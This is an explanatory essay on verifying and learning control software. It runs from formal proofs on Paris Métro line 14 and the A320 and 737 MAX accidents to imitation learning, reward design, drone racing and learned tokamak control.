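Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method, which builds proof into the writing of a program. They begin with an abstract description that lists the program's variables, the operations that change them and an invariant. For train doors, the invariant might be that they are open only when the train is standing still. A tool then generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for every operation to preserve the invariant. The engineers replace the abstract description with increasingly detailed ones, proving each time that the new version agrees with the last, until they reach one that a tool can translate into ordinary code.

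For line 14 they wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reports 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved about 92% of them automatically. People had to guide the remaining 8.1%, or some 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months, at about 15 proofs per working day. The proofs covered only the functions that matter for safety.

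According to the published account, testers found no bugs in the software after the engineers had completed the proofs, and none had been found in service. Much of this history comes from people with a stake in the method. CLEARSY, the company behind the B tools, says in its statement *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the control software is still in use on the extended line. The statement also quotes a manager at RATP, Paris's transport operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

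Airbus has used static analysis, which needs much less human effort but proves less. A static analyser examines a program without running it. It works out the range in which each variable could lie, then checks whether any value in that range could cause a run-time error, such as a division by zero or a number too large for its storage.

The braking rule could produce such an error if a programmer stored the threshold in centimetres as a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. At 60 m/s the threshold is 330 m, or 33,000 cm. On many processors the stored number would wrap round to −32,536, and since the gap is never below that, the car would not brake. The error appears only above 59.8 m/s (215 km/h), so tests at ordinary speeds would miss it. An analyser given the range 0 to 60 for v would flag it immediately.

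In 2003 Patrick Cousot's group in Paris used the analyser Astrée to prove that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The group later extended Astrée to the A380's software. Such analysers may raise false alarms because the ranges they calculate for variables can be wider than the real ones, and much of the work on Astrée went into removing these alarms for this type of program. A clean result shows that the software will not crash or overflow, but not that it flies the aircraft correctly.

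### Proofs written by language models

No algorithm can settle every question about whether a control program keeps a physical system safe, as Fulton and Platzer note, so experts have had to write much of each proof themselves. Proofs also have to be maintained as the proof software changes. The Autoware researchers had to redo earlier proofs about their model from scratch because newer releases of the theorem prover KeYmaera X had dropped some commands those proofs used.

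Language models can now do much of this work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 first analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, GPT-5 summarises what the attempt revealed, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tried this on five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear power plant's cooling system, with up to eight runs and $24 of model calls per problem.

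KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of the five problems. GPT-5 proved two when given the full record of its previous attempts and all five when given summaries. A human expert once took three days to prove the cooling problem. A language model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because KeYmaera X rejects any proof with a faulty step. Kabra and colleagues also had the system work out safe control rules, each with a proof, and it succeeded on four of the five.

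A proof about source code is useful only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning when translating it for the machine. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved one stage of such a compiler correct. Researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the results but wrote none of the formal proof. The theorem covers only source programs that terminate, so for a controller it would cover each pass through the control loop but not the loop as a whole, which is meant to run forever.

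Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested control code that language models wrote without proofs. The 301 tasks were for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run much of the interlock logic in factories. In each cycle, called a scan, a controller reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% gave the right outputs after every scan. When the models wrote programs directly, the success rate was 87% on the shortest tasks and 49% on the longest.

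One of the faulty programs, written by GPT-4o, was meant to shift four stored bits by one place and put a new bit in the first place. It copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so all four places ended up holding the new bit. A reset two scans later hid the mistake from any check of the final outputs. In a set of 157 such failures, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98. In a real plant, an output that is wrong for two scans may open a valve before it is corrected.

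Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 75% to 83% by having a model generate several programs, repair those that did not compile and choose one using tests it had written. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the engineering company ABB that draws diagrams of plant control logic from written requirements. It got 98.6% of the connections right and saved at least 94% of the labour. At that accuracy, a diagram with 1,000 connections would contain 14 errors on average, and someone would have to find them.

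Language models have clearly reduced the work of writing proofs, but it is uncertain how much they reduce the work of a whole project. The hand-guided proofs for line 14 took only 7.1 person-months, and the engineers also had to specify what the software should do and check that the specification was right. People had already written the equations and the safety condition for the verification problems that GPT-5 solved.

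### Lufthansa 2904 at Warsaw

A proof checks code against its requirements, so it cannot show that the requirements are wrong. Vehicle standards treat the two problems separately. According to the National Academies, ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, 1994) describes the logic that controlled its braking devices. The thrust reversers could open only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, needed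 either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both gears. The crew could not override these conditions.

The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They banked slightly to the right to counter an expected crosswind, but the wind was actually a tailwind of about 18 knots, well over the limit of 10. The aircraft landed fast and on one leg of its landing gear, with its wings still carrying much of its weight.

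| Time after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 770 m | Right gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 4 s | 1,113 m | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 s | 1,525 m | Left gear touches down and the interlocks release |
| 11 s | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully extended |
| 13 s | 1,830 m | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 s | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
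| 31 s | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 m beyond the runway and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died. The wheel-speed condition had not helped, probably because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and the wheels spun up slowly. By a rough calculation, the aircraft would have stopped just short of the end of the runway if it had decelerated from first contact at the average rate it achieved later.

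The logic kept the spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air, as required, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests a bug. The missing requirement was a liveness requirement, that the devices should work promptly whenever the aircraft is on the runway and the crew calls for them. No sensor directly measures whether the aircraft is on the runway, so the designers used compression of both shock absorbers as a substitute. For nine seconds, the aircraft was on the runway without both being compressed.

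The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation ranked the crew's decisions first among the causes because the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. It also listed the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor and asked Airbus to study an emergency override. An override might have saved the flight at Warsaw, but it would also have let pilots open the reversers in the air.

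### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would meet the handling rules and would feel enough like its predecessor for pilots to need no new simulator training. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, sets out the original logic:

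1. If a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold, move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail so as to push the nose down.
2. If the pilot uses the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, stop and wait 5 seconds.
3. If the measured angle is still too high, push the nose down again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that was the left sensor, a replacement part that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21°. MCAS therefore activated repeatedly, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches. After he handed over control, the first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the control column grew to 103 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing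 all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing 157 people, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Manufacturers do not have to trace which single failures could cause a "major" hazard. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser by 0.6°, the limit at high speed, although the limit at low speed was 2.5°. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim away the effect each time.

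Boeing also assumed, following guidance from the US regulator, that pilots would react within 3 seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than 2 seconds, but he did not use the trim switches until the first activation had run for 10 seconds. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, when another crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Neither crew had heard of MCAS, because it was not in the manuals or the training.

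KNKT concluded that using a single sensor had "met all certification requirements". Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault during the take-off run, when their readings already differed by 21°. Two sensors cannot show which reading is wrong, but MCAS only had to stay off when they disagreed. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and lets MCAS activate only once per high-angle event.

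The same aircraft also had the opposite fault, where the requirement was right and the code was wrong. Boeing required a cockpit alert on every 737 MAX whenever the two sensors disagreed by 10° or more for 10 seconds. The supplier's software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought, but Lion Air had not. Checking the code against the requirement would have caught this error, but MCAS would have passed the same check. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT lists the missing alert as a contributing factor in the crash, because a working alert could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor the night before.

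## How a decision rule is learned from demonstrations and rewards

People can brake for a cyclist in the rain without being able to explain how they recognised the cyclist. For tasks like this, engineers can have a computer search for a decision rule. In imitation learning, the computer looks for a rule that matches examples of good behaviour the engineers have collected. In reinforcement learning, it looks for a rule that scores well on a function they have written to score behaviour. Some driving systems use both methods.

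### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. For the braking car, developers would record a careful driver's gap, speed and choice every half second, then fit a network that outputs a probability of braking.

The network's weights start at random values. For each recorded state, a loss function measures how much the network's output differs from the driver's choice. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that choice, so a probability of 30% gives a loss of 1.2 and 90% gives 0.1. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

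A recording covers only the states the expert reaches. If the driver always brakes at least 50 m away at 20 m/s, the data contain no examples of travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m left. With only these two inputs, the fitted border between "hold" and "brake" probably extends sensibly into that region, but nobody can count on this when the input is a camera image. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in the game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before each obstacle. The imitator had no examples from right beside an obstacle, and it often got stuck there.

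### Compounding error

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in the states the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to err again, and in the worst case it errs at every later step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can then grow roughly as εT², which Ross and colleagues also give as an upper bound on the extra cost.

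With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 50 s of driving for the braking car, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per run. The worst-case average is about 5 per run, and doubling the length of the run raises it to about 19.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that quadratic growth can be avoided. For imitators that minimise the logarithmic loss described above and an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, it proves a guarantee that depends on the number of demonstrations and candidate rules, but not on the length of the run.

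That guarantee suits discrete choices such as "hold" or "brake", but errors can grow much faster when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. Take the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with an expert that applies u = −0.7x. If the demonstrations stay within 0.01 of zero, an imitator that learns u = −0.1x differs from the expert by at most 0.006 in any recorded state, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But the imitator's closed loop is x(k+1) = 1.1x(k), so a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps.

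Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that no method limited to recorded demonstrations can rule out such exponential growth on unstable plants in general. Errors can grow exponentially even on plants that are stable without any control, if the imitator is smooth and deterministic. The demonstrations may fit two different plants, each with its own expert, and an imitator that stays close enough to both experts can destabilise one of the plants.

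Better data can prevent this. A demonstration that started at x = 5 would expose an error of 3 in the imitator's first action. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain imitation works if the expert's states are spread widely enough. In their simulations on a stable plant, having the network commit to four or eight actions at a time also helped. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

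### Asking the expert again with DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, which collects examples in the states that the imitator itself reaches:

1. Record the expert and fit a first rule.
2. Let that rule act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new rule to all of it and return to step 2.

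One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. Plain imitation did not improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were too similar to include examples of recovery from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger's bound on the extra cost is roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own states and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the race track u is often small, because the expert can steer back to the middle. It is large for the braking car, because once the car has held speed at 20 m/s with 40 m left, no driver can stop it in time, so DAgger can make that mistake rarer but can't reduce the cost it adds.

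The method also needs an expert to answer thousands of questions, some about states just before a crash. In simulation, that expert can be another program. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small "teacher" network that receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles, then used DAgger to train a larger "student" that receives only images. On a driving test built from real scenes, plain imitation scored 18.6 and DAgger scored 30.1. The score rose to 33.2 when copies of the student also drove the other vehicles during training (self-play).

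In one example from Rowe and colleagues, a car trained by imitation kept going straight and hit a vehicle that was slowing to a stop. They attribute the collision to the scarcity of such situations in the training data. The student trained by self-play slowed down and steered around the vehicle.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a decision rule without expert demonstrations. The rule chooses actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm changes the rule to raise the total score.

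For the braking car, suppose the reward is −1 for each second of travel and −1,000 for a collision. Suppose that once the car has stopped, a separate parking routine moves it up to the obstacle at 8 km/h. Stopping too early then wastes time, because each remaining metre takes 0.45 s at 8 km/h but only 0.05 s at 20 m/s.

One family of methods estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step:

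Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Take α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle. Early in training, the estimate for holding speed is −2, which is far too optimistic. The car holds speed for half a second, for a reward of −0.5, and reaches 30 m, where the best estimate is already −1,001.5. The update gives

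−2 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 1,001.5 + 2) = −102

Braking at 40 m has a value of −6.3, from 3.3 s of braking and 3 s of parking, so one bad experience has changed the best action from "hold" to "brake". With exact physics and enough practice, the rule that maximises this reward has the same border as the rule proved safe earlier, at any speed above the parking pace.

The score of −1,001.5 shows a flaw in the reward. A collision is certain from 30 m. Braking would reduce the impact speed from 20 m/s to 6.3 m/s, but the car would take 2.3 s to reach the obstacle instead of 1.5 s, so braking scores 0.8 lower and the best-scoring action is to hit the obstacle at full speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy, which is to make the penalty depend on impact speed.

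For this small problem, the estimates fit in a table. When the states are images, there are too many for a table, so developers train a neural network to estimate Q.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the rule directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the program samples an action, and an update makes it more likely if the result was better than average:

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

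The symbol θ stands for the network's weights and A for the advantage, the amount by which the result exceeded the average from that state. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely.

Suppose the network gives braking at 40 m a probability of 50%, and holding speed leads to a total of −1,002. The average is then about −504, so braking has an advantage of 498. If a single weight sets the probability through an S-shaped curve and α is 0.001, one update after braking raises the probability of braking to 56%. If the car had held speed instead, the negative advantage would have raised the probability of braking by the same amount.

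El Mabsout notes that Q-learning methods can often reuse stored experience, while policy-gradient methods usually need a lot of fresh experience.

### The crash rate implied by a reward

With exact physics, the car can brake at the last safe moment without colliding. When braking varies, the reward has to balance time saved against the risk of a collision. Starting to brake one metre later saves 0.4 s, which adds 0.4 points to the score, while a collision subtracts 1,000. Braking one metre later therefore raises the expected score whenever it adds less than 4 in 10,000 to the probability of a collision.

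Suppose the stopping distance from 20 m/s follows a normal distribution with a mean of 33.3 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the car start braking at any distance. The best-scoring rules for three different penalties are then as follows:

| Penalty for a collision | Braking starts at | Resulting collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.4 m | 1 in 4,700 approaches |
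| 10,000 | 41.6 m | 1 in 54,000 approaches |
| 130 million | 45.3 m | 1 in a billion approaches |

A developer who chose 1,000 because it looked large has accepted one collision in 4,700 approaches, a rate that appears in no requirement. The much safer rule in the last row starts braking only 5 m earlier, but an algorithm that learns from its own collisions would need billions of practice approaches to find it unaided.

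*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to nine published reward functions, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving scored better at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The braking reward has a similar defect. It penalizes waiting, so a delay of more than 17 minutes scores worse than an immediate collision.

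Early in training, however, a very large penalty can keep a rule from improving, because a rule that still drives badly may score best by never moving and so get no practice. *Reward (Mis)design* suggests starting with a reasonably good rule, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Safety standards offer little help in choosing the right reward value. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a form that developers could turn into a reward.

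### Practice with randomised physics

Learning the penalty for a collision by trial and error requires collisions, so developers do most of this training in simulation. The simulator's physics never quite matches reality, and a rule may come to rely on details that the real system lacks. A common remedy is to draw new random values for road grip, brake strength, delay and sensor noise at the start of each practice run, so that the rule has to work across the whole range.

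The developers choose the range of simulated conditions and how often each occurs, and both choices affect safety. Suppose some simulated roads allow a deceleration of only 3 m/s², and the car needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. A rule whose only inputs are the gap and speed has to brake at the same point on every road. Braking early enough for the slippery roads adds 13.3 s on each dry road, while braking at the dry-road distance loses 1,000 points on each slippery one. If fewer than about 1.3% of the simulated roads are slippery, the best-scoring rule crashes on every slippery road.

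An engineer who designs for the worst road gets the same threshold however rare that road is.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a driving network through simulated practice. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran thousands of small worlds, each with up to 150 road users at once, all controlled by copies of the network. It added noise to the vehicles' motion and stretched, sheared and flipped the maps. It also gave each road user different reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights.

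A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-GPU computer. At the quoted price of under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000. Training used no human driving data, yet the network beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In one benchmark, 187 of the 44,097 scenarios ended in a collision, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the network was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of those 187.

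Later attempts have been less successful. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained similar networks for Tartu, Estonia, but they fell short of Gigaflow's results and ignored stop signs. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), networks trained by self-play rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves but did worse in traffic that followed a standard hand-written driving model.

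### What training produces

Training produces a list of numbers. A braking network with two inputs, 16 intermediate units and one output has 65. To make a decision, the computer multiplies the gap and speed by some of these numbers, adds others, applies a simple curve to each result and combines the results into a probability. The list does not contain the 43.3 m threshold at 20 m/s. An engineer can find such thresholds by trying many gaps and speeds, but if the network takes camera images as input, the engineer cannot try every possible image.

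The kart's steering rule had about 1,400 weights, one for each colour value in a shrunken image. The teacher network of Rowe and colleagues has 2.7 million, and Gigaflow's network has 6 million. Both receive lists of positions and speeds. Networks that work from raw sensor data also have to detect the vehicles, and they are usually much larger.

### Learned and coded parts of current driving systems

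The robotaxi company Waymo uses learned models for most of the processing between sensor input and driving decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. Waymo trains large teacher models, which are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller student models to reproduce their behaviour. It also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, and Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving.

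In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) says this layer enforces limits set by physics and traffic law. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so engineers apparently did not write it all by hand, as they do the interlocks on an airliner. The article does not specify how much of it is ordinary code.

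Tesla describes a more unified system. Kurek's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the abstract of a December 2025 talk, describes large "pixels-to-actuation" models that control the company's wheeled and legged robots. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy contrasts this approach with competitors' systems that separate perception, planning and control. The British company Wayve also favours one large network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would cost too much.

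Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models still hallucinate. All these executives are defending their own products, and the phrase "end-to-end" makes those products sound more different than they are. Waymo also trains its model end to end, meaning that errors in the final output can adjust weights all the way back to the sensors. But its model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which the separate layer can use to check a path.

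A learned driver may still rely on a designed controller to carry out its decisions. In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, the student network outputs a path and a linear-quadratic regulator makes the car follow it. Engineers can calculate the regulator's stability margins, but those margins don't measure whether the path itself is safe, such as whether it avoids a parked car.

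## Designed and learned controllers measured on the same task

To find out whether a learned controller works better than a designed one, researchers must run both on the same machine with the same goal. Drone racing comes close, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a crash costs little. Fusion research offers a second set of trials on much more expensive machines.

### Three controllers for a racing drone

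*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of flying a four-rotor drone through a seven-gate course as fast as possible.

- **Trajectory tracking.** A computer spends hours working out the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every instant. Model predictive control (MPC) then tries to keep the drone on that timetable.
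- **Contouring control.** This also uses MPC, but it follows a path that has no timetable. It trades progress along the path against distance from it, so a drone that falls behind doesn't have to catch up.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A small neural network practises in simulation with no path at all. It earns reward for getting closer to the next gate and loses 10 points for a collision, as much as it would earn for 10 m of progress.

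All three started from the same simple model of the drone. The two MPC methods planned with it, and the network trained on it, with random changes to the drag and thrust. The researchers then tested each controller on this nominal model, on a simulation with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 random starting positions and a delay of 40 ms. The results give the average lap time and the share of runs that succeeded:

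| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the nominal model, but it finished only 44% of its runs even there, because the tests varied the thrust and drag. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust throughout, which leaves none for correcting errors. When trajectory tracking flew the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch. Doyle's LQG example had much the same problem, because optimising for one exact plant used up the margin for any other.

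The learned policy clearly did best on the real drone, though its 85% success rate is not very reliable. If runs are independent, it would complete ten in a row only about 20% of the time. Song and colleagues don't say how many flights the figure comes from. With 20 flights, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. In a separate test with a more powerful drone, the learned policy completed all 15 of its laps, reaching 108 km/h and accelerations above 12 g.

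The designed methods were more dependable when they flew more slowly. Earlier researchers used trajectory tracking on the same course but planned for less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every run succeeded, with a lap time of 6.12 s, which is 14% slower than the learned policy. Contouring control averaged 5.8 s after an expert tuned it at the track for robustness, but Song and colleagues give no success rate for that version. On these figures, a team would choose the learned policy to win a race, but slow trajectory tracking if completing the course mattered more than speed. A learned policy with the same thrust limit might have been just as dependable, but the study did not include one.

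### Why the learned policy won

Reinforcement learning might have performed better because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. Song and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

In the first comparison, a network trained by reinforcement learning to minimise exactly the same tracking cost as MPC followed the planned trajectory less accurately than MPC did, on both the nominal and the realistic model. Both controllers achieved the optimal lap time of 4.9 s on the nominal model, and both failed on the realistic one. Reinforcement learning was therefore somewhat worse than MPC at optimising the same cost in this comparison.

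They then used the same learning algorithm to train a policy on each objective, this time without randomising the physics. The policy trained to track the trajectory failed on the realistic model, while the one trained to make progress towards the gates passed through all of them. It also flew closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

When a drone falls behind its timetable, the tracking cost rewards it for rushing to its scheduled position, even if that means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. The progress reward depends only on the positions of the drone and the next gate, so it does not push the drone to follow an outdated plan.

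However, the objective and the method are hard to separate completely. According to Song and colleagues, classical optimal control cannot optimise the progress reward because the reward's mathematical form is unsuitable for the solvers. If so, being able to use such an objective is itself an advantage of reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment is mainly evidence against planning a flight at the limit of the drone's thrust and then tracking it. An engineer could keep some thrust in reserve, as in the slower flights.

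The learned policy also relied on conventional engineering. It output a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a faster low-level controller carried out. In the flying arena, 36 motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position and orientation 400 times a second, so the policy did not need to estimate the drone's position from its onboard camera.

In June 2022, Song and colleagues raced a learned policy against three professional pilots in Zurich. The pilots, two of whom had won international titles, had a week to practise on the course. The policy had trained for ten minutes on a workstation. It set the best lap times and was more consistent than any of the pilots, but it also had nearly perfect measurements and a shorter delay, so the results reflect differences in sensing as well as flying.

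### Magnetic control of fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable. Any small movement up or down then grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe the conventional controller as a chain of separate parts:

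1. Before the experiment, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the desired shape.
2. During the experiment, separate PID loops correct the plasma's vertical position, its radial position and the electric current flowing through it. Engineers have to design these loops so that they don't interfere with one another.
3. An outer loop estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and adjusts the coil currents.

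This usually works well, but each new plasma shape requires a lot of expert design work. Degrave and colleagues replaced the whole chain with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network takes in the magnetic measurements and the targets, and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in simulation. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network.

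In the main test, the network changed the plasma's current, shape and position in a planned sequence lasting just under a second. The root-mean-square error was 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, well within the 5 kA and 2 cm that the researchers considered reasonable aims. Those aims are not results from a conventional controller, so meeting them does not show that the network was more accurate than PID.

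The earlier learned controller may well have been less accurate than a classical one. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study by many of the same researchers, aimed to reduce an "accuracy gap" between learned and classical controllers. The learned controllers tended to settle slightly off target, as a purely proportional controller does, so the researchers gave the network the accumulated error as an extra input, much like PID's integral term. They also reshaped the reward. In simulation, their changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

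The stronger argument for the learned controller in these experiments is that it saves design work. Degrave and colleagues used it to hold two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 ms, which mainly required a new starting state and a new reward function. They think existing methods could probably have done this too, but only with much more effort.

### Learned control at TCV, DIII-D and SPARC since 2022

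Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) later tried learned magnetic control on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, they replaced the standard shape controller, including the software that estimates the plasma's shape, with neural networks. They trained their first networks mostly on plasmas with little external heating. When one controlled a more strongly heated plasma, it kept the centre in place but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall.

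A second set of networks, trained on a wider range of pressures, did not have this problem. Over 11 discharges, one of them usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm. It was much less accurate at the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, with a typical vertical error of 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues consider a controller reliable only within the range of conditions it was trained on, and suggest that a power plant should treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate its protection systems.

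A later network can also work with missing sensors. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, randomly disabled about 30% of the magnetic sensors in each practice run. The resulting policy doesn't need to know which sensors have failed, whereas with the conventional system, engineers have to adjust the shape estimate by hand between discharges when a new pattern of sensors fails. In simulation, the policy's average shape error was 2 cm on an unfamiliar but ordinary shape and up to 5.2 cm on extreme ones. On the real machine, it carried out two shape changes.

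At TCV, some researchers have returned part of the job to designed controllers. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, use a network only to convert a desired plasma shape into target currents for the coils. Classical controllers then produce those currents, stabilise the plasma and enforce the machine's limits. This arrangement shaped the plasma more accurately than the standard method of calculating the currents in advance. The researchers chose it partly because they were concerned about whether end-to-end learned controllers transfer reliably from simulation and are compatible with protecting the machine. Researchers have also demonstrated MPC on TCV, so learned controllers can now be compared with a stronger designed controller than a set of PID loops.

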